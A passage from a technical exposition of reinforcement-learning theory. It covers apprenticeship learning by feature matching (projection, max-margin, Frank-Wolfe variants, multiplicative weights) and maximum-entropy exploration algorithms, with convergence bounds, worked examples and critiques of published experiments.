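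Apprenticeship learning is therefore a convex MDP with f(d) = ½‖μ − μ_E‖², which is convex in d because μ is linear in d. With one feature for each state-action pair, μ is d itself.

### The projection algorithm

The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms starts with an arbitrary policy and sets μ̄ to its feature expectations. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Set the reward weights to the gap, w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
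2. Find an optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s).
3. Compute the new policy's feature expectations μₖ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μₖ.

A feature earns a positive reward if the expert has more of it than the current average, and a negative reward if the expert has less. In the corridor, suppose the features are the shares of Left and Right, and the expert goes left seven times in ten. If the algorithm starts with "always left", Right earns a positive reward, so the best response is "always right". The algorithm then finds the point closest to the expert on the line between the two policies' features. This point matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops after one round, with weights of 0.7 on "always left" and 0.3 on "always right".

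Most problems take longer, but a triangle argument bounds the number of rounds. Let δ be the distance from μ̄ to μ_E before a round, and let a be the distance from μ_E to μₖ. The new policy earns at least as much as the expert under the current reward, so the lines from μ_E to μ̄ and to μₖ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The new distance is the height h of the triangle with corners μ_E, μ̄ and μₖ, measured from its longest side. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, 1/h² = 1/δ² + 1/a², and a wider angle makes h smaller. Since a is at most √n, every round adds at least 1/n to 1/δ². After N rounds the distance is at most √(n/(N + 1)), so n/ε² rounds are enough to reduce it to ε. For ten features and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 rounds.

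Abbeel and Ng's bound has an extra factor of log(n/ε), because they assume that every round makes as little progress as the final one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) removed the logarithm by showing that the algorithm is a case of Frank-Wolfe. The gradient of ½‖μ − μ_E‖² is μ − μ_E, so the reward in step 1 is the negative gradient at the average so far. Step 2 minimises a linear function over the achievable feature expectations. Step 4 chooses the step size, and so the weight of each round, by line search, taking the best point on the line.

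The projection algorithm projects the expert's point onto a line, not onto the polytope of achievable feature expectations. That polytope can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵ for a five-by-five grid with four actions.

The triangle argument holds only if μ_E is achievable. An estimate of μ_E from a few recordings may fall outside the polytope. The line search then has to stop at μₖ, because going further would give some policy a negative weight.

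### Zigzags and how to avoid them

Suppose there is one state with three actions and one feature for each action. The expert chooses actions 1 and 2 equally often and never chooses action 3. The algorithm starts with action 3. Its best responses then alternate between actions 1 and 2, and each reduces the weight of action 3 only a little. After four rounds, action 3 still has a weight of 0.11 in the mixture.

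Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, describe this zigzag as typical of Frank-Wolfe when the solution lies on the boundary of the set. According to Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Gradient Methods*, Wolfe suggested "away steps" as a remedy in 1970, and Holloway presented another, the fully corrective variant, in 1974.

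With away steps, the algorithm keeps a list of the policies in the mixture and their weights. In each round it compares two directions, towards the best response and away from the listed policy with the highest cost, and takes the steeper one. An away step shrinks that policy's weight and scales up the others. The weight cannot go below zero, and the algorithm removes the policy from the list if its weight reaches zero.

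The fully corrective variant adds the best response to the list and then recomputes all the weights, so that μ̄ is the point closest to μ_E among all mixtures of the policies found so far. The distances to the expert in the three-action example are as follows.

| Round | Projection | With away steps | Fully corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.225 | 1.225 | 1.225 |
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
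| 2 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.002 | 0 |

Zahavy and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the max-margin method, is the fully corrective variant, though Abbeel and Ng derived it differently. In each round, it looks for weights w of length at most 1 under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the largest possible margin. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem when it separates one point from a set of others. The best w points towards the expert from the closest mixture of the old policies, which is also the direction of the negative gradient after full correction. The Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the method as a contest between a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the agent's past policies and a learner that looks for a policy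 the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Adversarial imitation with neural networks has the same structure.

Abbeel and Ng compared the max-margin and projection methods on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About one region in ten carried a reward, and 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. Over 40 runs the two methods converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead. Zahavy and colleagues write that the max-margin method has the better theoretical rate and that Abbeel and Ng observed this advantage in experiments, but the claim about the experiments doesn't match these results.

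### The linear rate and its constant

Convergence is linear if every round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so that each further correct digit costs the same number of rounds. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved this for both remedies, under the condition that f is L-smooth and σ-strongly convex and the set is a polytope. For away steps, the version that Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues use amounts to

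f(μ̄_N) − f(μ∗) ≤ (f(μ̄₀) − f(μ∗)) · exp(−ρN), with ρ = σC²/(8LM²).

The published expression does not subtract the minimum f(μ∗), an omission that is harmless only if the expert is achievable. M is the diameter of the polytope, and C is its facial distance, the smallest distance between any face and the convex hull of the corners not on that face. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi call this the pyramidal width.

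The squared distance to the expert has L = σ = 1 as a function of μ, so ρ = C²/(8M²). It is usually not strongly convex as a function of d, because many occupancy measures share the same μ when there are few features. The theorem therefore applies to the polytope of feature expectations, not directly to K.

Plain Frank-Wolfe also converges linearly if the solution lies in the interior of the set. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues explain that this condition is not guaranteed in apprenticeship learning, because an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary of the set, and an estimate of the expert may lie outside it.

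*Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) points out that the width is positive whenever the number of corners is finite. The width can still be tiny. In the three-action example, C² is 1.5 and M² is 2, so ρ is fairly large, at 0.094. But suppose a robot walks a fixed circuit through n rooms and decides in each room whether to switch on a lamp, with one feature for each lamp. The polytope is a cube, C/M is 1/n and ρ is 1/(8n²). With 100 rooms, the theorem guarantees only that the error halves every 55,000 rounds.

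Rarely visited states are worse, because two policies that differ only in such a state have almost the same feature expectations. If these policies are corners separated by a thousandth of the diameter, ρ is at most 1/(8 · 10⁶), and the guaranteed halving takes over five million rounds. Even if the diameter is as large as √n, the bound from the triangle argument is then stronger for roughly the first 150 million rounds. Nobody would run the algorithm for that long, so the linear rate is of little practical relevance in such an environment. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues leave bounding the facial distance in terms of the MDP as an open problem.

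Away steps still had a clear advantage in their experiments, which compared the two algorithms over 100 rounds on a five-by-five grid and 50 rounds in a driving simulator, with ten runs each. The best responses came from Q-learning and the feature expectations from averaging 300 or 1,000 simulated runs, so neither was exact, although the theorem requires both to be. The gap between the algorithms widened when these computations became more accurate, which is plausible because noise in the estimates limits how close an algorithm can get to the expert. They also prove that Frank-Wolfe with estimated gradients keeps its 1/N rate if the number of simulated runs per round grows in proportion to the square of the round number.

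### A game against every possible reward

The distance to the expert has a second meaning, which comes out if f is the plain norm ‖μ − μ_E‖ instead of its square. To find the conjugate, substitute z = y − μ_E in the definition:

f∗(λ) = λ · μ_E + the largest value, over all z, of λ · z − ‖z‖.

The dual norm ‖λ‖∗ is the largest value of λ · z over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. If ‖λ‖∗ ≤ 1, then λ · z never exceeds ‖z‖, so the best choice is z = 0 and f∗(λ) = λ · μ_E. If ‖λ‖∗ > 1, some z has λ · z > ‖z‖, and scaling it up makes the surplus as large as one likes, so f∗(λ) is infinite. The reward player must therefore stay within the unit ball of the dual norm, and the payment is

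g(μ, λ) = λ · (μ − μ_E).

With reward weights w = −λ, the payment is w · μ_E − w · μ, the expert's lead over the apprentice. The distance from the expert is therefore the expert's largest lead under any reward in the ball. The choice of norm determines which rewards are in the ball. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the distance is the largest absolute difference in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, which Abbeel and Ng bound in their condition on w∗.

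These payoffs are linear in λ, so the reward player needs mirror descent here. Abbeel and Ng's method can use follow-the-leader because its objective is the squared distance.

### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that an apprentice who matches a bad expert will be just as bad. They changed the game so that its value is

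v∗ = max over mixtures ψ, min over w, of w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E,

where the entries of w are non-negative and add up to 1, and features lie between −1 and 1. A reward player with only non-negative weights cannot punish the apprentice for having more of a feature than the expert. The designer must therefore know the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never bad. "No collision" can serve as a feature, for example, but "collision" cannot.

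The value v∗ is never negative, because the minimax theorem lets the reward player move first without changing the value, and for any fixed w the best policy does at least as well as the expert. If some policy exceeds the expert in every feature, v∗ is positive, and the policy that attains v∗ is better than the expert for every permitted w∗.

The minimised function is now the largest shortfall in any feature, f(μ) = maxᵢ (μ_E(i) − μ(i)). It is convex but not a distance, since it is negative when the apprentice beats the expert on every feature. Zahavy and colleagues instead list the algorithm as minimising the largest absolute difference. This fits only if the designer does not know the signs of the reward weights and adds the negative of every feature, together with a feature that is always zero. Syed and Schapire point out that this forces v∗ to zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating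 the expert.

Their algorithm uses multiplicative weights for the reward player and best responses for the policy player. All features start with weight 1. In each of N rounds:

1. Divide the weights by their sum to get w.
2. Find an optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s) and compute its feature expectations μₖ.
3. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β to the power (μₖ(i) − μ_E(i) + 2)/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / N)).

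Because β is below 1, a feature loses weight fastest where the apprentice is furthest ahead of the expert, and the reward shifts to the features where it lags. The result is a mixture that gives each of the N policies probability 1/N. Its expected reward is at least the expert's plus v∗ − ε, with high probability, if there are enough recordings and

N ≥ 9 ln n / (2ε′²).

If the best responses are exact, the recordings long enough and the features adequate, ε′ is ε/3. The logarithm comes from multiplicative weights, because the divergence from equal weights to any single feature is ln n and the largest entry of a loss gradient does not grow with n. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 930,000 rounds with ten features and 2.8 million with a thousand. For the projection algorithm, the triangle argument gives 100,000 and 10 million. The two bounds allow for different errors, so their growth with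 n is more informative than their absolute values.

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions. A second, bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
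|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, μ_E is zero, so the apprentice maximises its reward under the worst permitted w. The apprentice trained on the bad expert has the same results as the one with no expert, so its improvement apparently came from the signs of the features and not from the demonstrations. No policy drives faster than the fast expert, so the reward player can prevent the apprentice from beating that expert by putting all the weight on speed, and v∗ = 0. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the apprentice will do about as well as the fast expert. The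 drop from 1.1 to 0.5 collisions per second goes beyond this guarantee, and the paper gives no error bars for it.

### From a mixture to a usable policy

Both algorithms end with a list of policies and a weight for each. The direct way to use them is to draw one policy at the start of each run, with probability equal to its weight, and follow it to the end. The expected features are then the weighted average of the policies' expected features. Syed and Schapire weight the policies equally. Abbeel and Ng find the weights by solving a quadratic program for the mixture closest to the expert. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues update the weights while the algorithm runs, so they don't need to solve a quadratic program at the end.

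One can also convert the mixture into a single stochastic policy with the same feature expectations by applying the division rule to the weighted average of the occupancy measures. This requires the full occupancy measure of every policy on the list, whereas the algorithms need only n numbers for each policy.

Abbeel and Ng's third option is to let the designer examine the policies and pick one. The mixture's expected reward is a weighted average of its members' rewards, so if the mixture comes within ε of the expert under w∗, at least one member does too. Syed and Schapire note that the same holds for their guarantee. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of n + 1 policies can reproduce any mixture of a longer list, so the designer needs to examine at most n + 1. But which of them is good depends on w∗, so the designer must be able to recognise good behaviour on seeing it. Picking one policy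 also fails if the expert goes left seven times in ten because the split itself matters, and each policy in the mixture always goes left or always goes right.

In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other cars, and could use three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style with 15 features. For the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the chosen policy 60.4%. Both had almost no collisions. For the "nasty" style, which hits as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the policy. The policy matched the demonstrator's lane use less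 closely in this style, spending 32% of the time in the middle lane compared with the demonstrator's 47%.

Nobody had specified a true reward for scoring these policies, so Abbeel and Ng judged from videos and feature expectations that the algorithm had captured all five styles. In their grid experiments the reward was known, and the best policy on the list came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than three simpler methods needed. One of these methods copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a fixed rule for each region of the grid, which was too inflexible to reach the expert's level.

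## Maximum-entropy exploration: covering the state space without a task reward

An agent in a new environment may have neither a reward to maximise nor an expert to imitate. Hazan and colleagues proposed that such an agent should learn to visit all states as evenly as possible. Its data then cover the whole environment and can help with tasks that nobody has specified yet. As a convex MDP, the goal is to minimise the negative entropy

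f(d) = Σ d(s) log d(s),

where d(s) is the share of visits to state s, added up over the actions. The logarithms are natural, so entropy comes in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

### State entropy and action entropy

Reinforcement learning more often uses the entropy of the policy's actions than the entropy of the states it visits. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for training neural-network policies, adds to the reward a bonus proportional to the entropy of the action probabilities in the current state. The bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action too early, but it does not depend on where the agent goes. With no other reward, the best policy for soft actor-critic chooses all actions with equal probability in every state.

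Random actions can be a poor way to explore. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, compared several policies in Double Chain, a row of 31 states. The agent chooses left or right for 20 steps, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. If it starts in the middle, random actions take it to either end in about one episode in 1,240, while always choosing left takes it to the left end in about 71% of episodes.

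In a comparison on Double Chain, the policy that maximises the entropy of visits covered the chain most evenly. The policy that maximises trajectory entropy, the entropy of the agent's whole path, was almost the same as acting at random. Trajectory entropy is the sum of the expected entropies of the actions and transitions along the path, so maximising it is the problem that soft actor-critic solves when the reward is the entropy of the next state. Double Chain is nearly deterministic, so the action entropies dominate this sum, and choosing actions uniformly at random maximises them.

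The entropy of state-action pairs is the entropy of the states plus the average entropy of the actions in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state. To cover all pairs evenly, an agent needs both entropies to be high.

### The algorithm and its two oracles

Hazan and colleagues assume that two subroutines, which they call oracles, are available:

- The planner receives a reward for each state and returns a policy whose expected reward is within ε₁ of the best.
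- The density estimator receives a policy or a mixture of policies and returns its state shares, with an error of at most ε₀ in each entry.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies with weights that add up to 1. It starts with one arbitrary policy and repeats four steps for T rounds:

1. The density estimator returns an estimate d̂ of the current mixture's state shares.
2. The reward for each state becomes −∇f(d̂), so that rarely visited states earn more.
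3. The planner returns a policy for this reward.
4. The new policy joins the list with weight η, and all the old weights shrink by the factor 1 − η.

The output is the final mixture, whose visits are spread evenly over many episodes but not necessarily within one.

This is Frank-Wolfe with a fixed step size. Zahavy and colleagues list it as Follow the Leader against a best response. With a fixed step size η, Follow the Leader has to weight recent rounds more heavily, because a policy's weight is multiplied by 1 − η in every round after it joins the list.

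### Why the entropy needs smoothing

Without smoothing, the reward is −log d(s) − 1, which is infinite for an unvisited state. When d(s) is small but not zero, a small error in estimating it can still cause a large error in the reward. If d(s) is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, the estimate is off by only 0.0009, but the reward is off by 2.3.

With Hazan and colleagues' small constant σ inside the logarithm, the function to minimise is

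f_σ(d) = Σ d(s) log(d(s) + σ).

The reward becomes

r(s) = −log(d(s) + σ) − d(s)/(d(s) + σ).

If three states have visit shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and σ = 0.01, the reward for the first state is −log 0.71 − 0.7/0.71 = 0.34 − 0.99 ≈ −0.64. The rewards for the other two are about 0.61 and 1.30. An unvisited state would have a reward of −log 0.01 ≈ 4.61, which is large but finite. Only the differences between the rewards matter, not their signs, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which policy is best.

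Because log(1 + x) is at most x, the smoothed objective f_σ(d) exceeds f(d) by at most Sσ, where S is the number of states. A smaller σ therefore keeps the problem closer to the original, but makes the gradient more sensitive to changes in d. The second derivative of f_σ in each entry d(s) is (d(s) + 2σ)/(d(s) + σ)², which can be as large as 2/σ.

Suppose the algorithm starts with "always left" in the three-room corridor, with σ = 0.01 and η = 0.01. The reward is 4.61 in Right, which the agent has never visited, and −0.25 in Left, so the planner returns "always right". It does so for 69 rounds, until the weight of "always left" falls below one half. It then alternates between the two policies. Because the step size is fixed, the weights stay within 0.01 of the solution, an even split, but don't converge to it.

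### The convergence theorem

Hazan and colleagues prove their theorem for any convex f that is β-smooth, where β corresponds to the constant L in the general game. They state everything for the concave function −f. They also assume that the gradient changes by at most β times the largest change in any entry of d, and that a constant B bounds f and every entry of its gradient.

Let dₜ be the state shares of the mixture after t rounds, v those of the policy that joins next, and d∗ the best achievable shares. The gap is Δₜ = f(dₜ) − f(d∗). The proof shows that each round removes a fraction η of the gap, apart from a small error.

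1. The mixture moves from dₜ to dₜ + η(v − dₜ). By smoothness, f(dₜ₊₁) ≤ f(dₜ) + η∇f(dₜ) · (v − dₜ) + ½βη²‖v − dₜ‖². The squared distance between two probability distributions is at most 2, so the last term is at most βη².
2. The planner worked with the cost ∇f(d̂) instead of ∇f(dₜ). No entry of the two differs by more than βε₀. Since v and d∗ each add up to 1, exchanging one cost for the other changes the expected cost of each by at most βε₀. The planner's own error is at most ε₁, so ∇f(dₜ) · v ≤ ∇f(dₜ) · d∗ + 2βε₀ + ε₁.
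3. A convex function lies above its tangents, so ∇f(dₜ) · (d∗ − dₜ) ≤ f(d∗) − f(dₜ) = −Δₜ.

Putting the three together gives

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − η)Δₜ + η(2βε₀ + ε₁ + βη).

Over T rounds the starting gap shrinks by the factor (1 − η)ᵀ, which is at most e^(−ηT). The errors form a geometric series whose sum is at most 2βε₀ + ε₁ + βη. If the starting gap is at most B,

Δ_T ≤ B·e^(−ηT) + 2βε₀ + ε₁ + βη.

To bring this below a target ε, Hazan and colleagues set ε₁ = 0.1ε and ε₀ = η = 0.1ε/β. The last three terms then add up to 0.4ε. The first falls to 0.1ε once

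T ≥ 10 · (β/ε) · log(10B/ε).

The total is 0.5ε, so the constants leave some room to spare. The preprint and the version Hazan and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019 use the same constants. The published version also covers planners that search only a restricted class of policies, such as neural networks of a given size. The guarantee is then relative to the best policy in that class. The same proof covers the best mixture of policies from the class, because a mixture can't earn more under a fixed reward than its best member.

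The logarithm comes from the fixed step size. The general game uses shrinking steps, so it takes only on the order of β/ε rounds and doesn't require choosing ε in advance.

### What the theorem costs for entropy

The number of rounds in the theorem does not depend on the number of states, which Hazan and colleagues present as one of its strengths. For entropy, however, the states come back in through β. To keep the smoothing error small they choose σ = ε/(20S), which makes β = 2/σ = 40S/ε. Entropy is at most log S, and the condition becomes

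T ≥ (400S/ε²) · log(10 log S / ε).

With 100 states and ε = 0.1, this is about 24 million rounds, each of which requires solving a planning problem and storing a policy. For the three-room corridor, it is about 560,000 rounds with a step of 0.0000083, although 69 rounds with a step of 0.01 were enough to reach an almost even split.

In an unknown environment, both oracles have to learn from episodes. The planner follows E³, an older algorithm that divides states into known and unknown. A state is known once the agent has tried every action there at least m times. The planner uses its counts to build a model in which reaching an unknown state earns the maximum reward forever after. The best policy in this model either does well in the real environment or soon reaches an unknown state, where the agent takes the action it has tried least. The planner runs each candidate policy for n episodes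 and returns the first one that never reaches an unknown state. It keeps its counts between rounds, so what it learns about the environment under one reward stays useful under all later ones.

The density estimator simply runs the mixture for many episodes and counts visits. It starts afresh in every round, because the mixture has changed.

Up to constants and logarithms, the two oracles together need

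S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶

episodes, where A is the number of actions. The planner accounts for the first term:

- There are SA state-action pairs to try.
- The number of trials per pair grows with S, since each pair has up to S possible next states, and with 1/ε², since sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.
- Errors in the transition probabilities build up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and compensating for this takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many trials.
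- It takes about 1/ε episodes to notice that a policy escapes with probability ε.

The second term comes from the density estimator. Reaching an accuracy of ε₀ takes about 1/ε₀² episodes per round, and ε₀ has to be of order ε/β, so β/ε rounds take about β³/ε³ episodes. For a naturally smooth goal, β is a constant and the term grows only as 1/ε³. For entropy, β is proportional to S/ε, so the term becomes S³/ε⁶, and halving ε multiplies it by 64.

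With the paper's constants, the density estimates alone require more than 10²³ episodes for 100 states and ε = 0.1. The theorem shows that the algorithm's complexity is polynomial, but it is of little use for predicting how long the algorithm would take in practice.

### Experiments with simulated bodies

Hazan and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, using a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm as the planner. The tasks in the preprint are MountainCar, Pendulum and Ant (a four-legged robot). The conference version replaces MountainCar with Humanoid.

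| Task | State dimensions | Density estimate | Planner | Training per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 10 × 9 grid | REINFORCE | 400 episodes |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 × 8 grid | REINFORCE | 200 episodes |
| Ant | 29, reduced to 7 | grid | soft actor-critic | 30 episodes of 5,000 steps |
| Humanoid | 376 | kernel density estimate | soft actor-critic | 30 episodes of 5,000 steps |

REINFORCE is a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. For Ant, the seven dimensions are the robot's position on the ground (two numbers) and five random combinations of the other 27 coordinates. Only the density estimator used this reduced description, while the planner used the full state. The grid has 16 bins for each position coordinate and 15 for each of the others, which makes about 194 million cells. Each density estimate used 100,000 steps, so most cells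 had an estimated share of zero in every round.

Hazan and colleagues report that the entropy of the state visits rose steadily in every task and that the agent learned to reach the available states within a small number of rounds. In Ant, mixtures of more policies reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, averaged over 20 runs.

These experiments did not maximise entropy directly. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to d, which amounts to

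f(d) = −(1/S) Σ log(d(s) + σ).

The reward is now 1/(S(d(s) + σ)). With σ = 0.01, states with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 earn 0.47, 1.59 and 3.03, and an unvisited state would earn 33.3. Hazan and colleagues chose this goal because it encourages the agent to visit new states more aggressively than entropy does.

The conference version sets σ = 1/√S, which makes this effect much weaker. On Pendulum's grid of 64 cells, σ is 0.125, eight times each cell's share under even coverage. The reward for an unvisited cell is then only 12.5% higher than for a cell with an even share. In return, the objective becomes very smooth, with a second derivative of at most 1/(Sσ²) = 1, so β no longer grows with the number of states. But f now differs by only about 0.083 between an agent that never leaves one cell and an agent that visits all 64 evenly, so ε has to be very small for the guarantee to be informative.

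The only baseline chose its actions at random, which is easy to beat when exploring takes many steps in the same direction, as in Double Chain. The experiments show that the method can work with neural networks and rough density estimates, but they do not compare it with other exploration methods, such as bonuses for surprising observations. Hazan and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept.

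### A forecaster and a sampler

Tiapkin and colleagues removed the demanding density estimates by treating the problem as a prediction game. A forecaster predicts a distribution d̄ over the state-action pairs the agent will visit. A sampler then moves through the environment and receives a reward of log(1/d̄(s, a)) for each pair it visits, so the reward is highest for pairs to which the forecaster assigned the lowest probability.

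If the sampler's occupancy measure is d, its expected reward is

Σ d(s, a) log(1/d̄(s, a)) = entropy of d + KL(d, d̄),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. The forecaster's best choice is therefore d̄ = d, which leaves the sampler with the entropy of d. A sampler that wants to do well against a good forecaster has to maximise entropy.

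Tiapkin and colleagues present this game as an alternative to the Fenchel game of the smoothed entropy, but it is itself a Fenchel game for the unsmoothed entropy, with the forecaster as the reward player and the sampler as the policy player. On probability distributions, the conjugate of negative entropy is f∗(λ) = log Σ e^λ. If the reward player chooses λ = log d̄, the conjugate is log 1 = 0 and the payoff λ · d − f∗(λ) is Σ d log d̄, which is minus the sampler's reward. Considering only cost vectors of this form loses no generality, because adding a constant to every entry of λ changes both terms equally and leaves the payoff the same.

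Their algorithm, EntGame, works with episodes of H steps and keeps a separate forecast for each step. In each episode:

1. The forecaster predicts each pair in proportion to its past visits plus 1.
2. The sampler computes a best response in a model estimated from all past episodes, with a bonus for pairs it has rarely tried.
3. The agent runs this policy for a single episode and updates the counts.

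The result is again a mixture, with equal weight on the policies from all episodes. The extra 1 in the forecaster's counts serves the same purpose as σ. Suppose there are three pairs and an agent has visited them 7, 2 and 1 times in ten one-step episodes. The forecasts are 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13, and the rewards are 0.49, 1.47 and 1.87. As the number of episodes grows, the extra visit matters less, so the smoothing fades without the need to choose σ.

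One episode per round is enough for the forecaster because the final error depends only on the visit shares averaged over all rounds, and averaging largely cancels out the randomness of single episodes. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, needs an accurate density estimate in every round.

The table gives the number of episodes each algorithm needs to come within ε of the highest entropy, up to constants and logarithms. It follows a comparison by Tiapkin and colleagues, who replaced 1/(1 − γ) with H in the older bounds and multiplied the leading terms of those bounds by H², because their setting allows the transition probabilities to change from step to step. Toc-UCRL2 is a 2019 algorithm by Wang Chi Cheung. MetaEnt is Tiapkin and colleagues' name for Zahavy and colleagues' method for this problem. In the table, δ is the permitted probability of failure.

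| Algorithm | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| Toc-UCRL2 | H⁴S²A/ε² + H³S/ε³ |
| MetaEnt | H⁴S²A/(δ²ε²) + H³S/ε³ |
| EntGame | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε |

With EntGame, halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by about four. The comparison with Hazan and colleagues' algorithm is not exact, because the two algorithms maximise slightly different quantities. Theirs maximises the entropy of the time-averaged state distribution, while EntGame maximises the sum of the entropies of the state-action distributions at each step. An agent that is always in one state at step 1 and another at step 2, and always takes the same action, has some entropy by the first measure and none by the second.

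RegEntGame, the last algorithm in the table, splits the entropy of state-action pairs into the entropy of the states and the entropy of the actions given the states. The forecaster predicts only the states, and the sampler plans as in soft actor-critic, with a bonus for the entropy of its actions. This bonus makes the planning problem strongly curved, so errors in the estimated model have less effect. But the agent must first explore the environment in a separate phase to build that model, which leads to the term H⁸S⁴A/ε.

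This term is so large that RegEntGame's bound is better than EntGame's only if ε is below roughly 1/(H⁴S²). In Double Chain, with H = 20 and S = 31, ε must be below 0.000000007, so the improvement matters mainly for theory. When S is large, covering the states evenly is easier than learning enough about an environment to solve any task later. The latter takes at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes, while RegEntGame's leading term grows only in proportion to S. The theorem is inconsistent about the horizon, since it requires a number of game rounds that grows with H³ but gives a total that grows with H², though this doesn't affect the comparison in S.

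Tiapkin and colleagues did not run Hazan and colleagues' algorithm in Double Chain, so only the bounds support their own algorithm's advantage over it. They had no lower bound for the problem and conjectured that the best possible rate is of order 1/ε.

### One policy instead of a mixture

In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) compute a single stochastic policy without using a mixture of policies or density estimates. They also drop discounting, because it gives little weight to distant states. With γ = 0.9, a state that takes 50 steps to reach can receive at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the discounted visits.

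The EVE algorithm uses a result from earlier work on agents penalized for departing from a reference policy π₀. The result starts with the matrix of probabilities that one state-action pair follows another under π₀, and multiplies the probabilities of leaving each pair by e^r, where r is that pair's reward. The new matrix has a left eigenvector u and a right eigenvector v, which are vectors it only rescales when multiplied with them from that side. In a deterministic environment, the best policy is proportional to π₀ · u, and its long-run share of visits to each pair is u · v.

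EVE sets the reward to r = −log(u · v), so that the reward refers to the visits of the same policy that it produces. In the simplest case, substituting this into the equations for u and v and writing q = log u gives the update

q(s, a) ← ½ log(average of e^q over the next pairs) − ½ log(sum of e^(−q) over the preceding pairs),

where the transition chances under π₀ serve as weights in both terms. The update raises q for pairs that lead to promising places and lowers it for pairs that are easy to get to. Once q has converged, EVE takes the resulting policy as the new reference and repeats the process. The penalty disappears as successive policies become the same, and only the entropy of the visits remains.

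Lemma 1 does not rule this out, because it applies to agents whose only objective is to maximise a fixed reward. The penalty makes the agent's objective non-linear, so even with a fixed reward there can be a single optimum that is stochastic.

Adamczyk and colleagues compared EVE with Hazan and colleagues' algorithm and several others on one small grid world, where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start. Over five starting points, EVE reached a higher entropy in fewer updates and came close to the largest value possible for any distribution. Some of the other methods computed the reward only from the latest policy's visits. These methods oscillated until Adamczyk and colleagues blended each new reward with the old ones. The game explains this oscillation. In the corridor, an agent rewarded only for correcting its latest policy would switch between "always left" and "always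 right" forever.

The agents in this experiment had the full transition table, so the result is about computing time, not the number of episodes. EVE also needs to know each pair's predecessors, which an agent in an unknown environment would have to learn. The convergence proof also requires that the environment not be periodic. The corridor is periodic because the agent is in Middle at every second step.

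### Other uses of the mixture, and a limit of entropy

*Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, a 2025 paper on maximum state entropy, keeps Hazan and colleagues' mixture but has N agents make Frank-Wolfe updates in parallel. It proves that this converges N times faster with the same two kinds of oracle. If every agent calls a planner in every round, the total number of planner calls stays about the same and only the waiting time falls.

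*Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to reach many goal states evenly, without requiring it to cover other states. The reward for a goal falls as the mixture visits it more often, but it never becomes negative and stays above the reward for any non-goal state. The algorithm estimates visit shares only for goals that appear in its sampled episodes, which avoids the hardest part of density estimation in a large environment. Because it can't reward a goal it hasn't found, it starts with a separate exploration phase that uses random network distillation, a method that rewards the agent for observations a neural network predicts badly.

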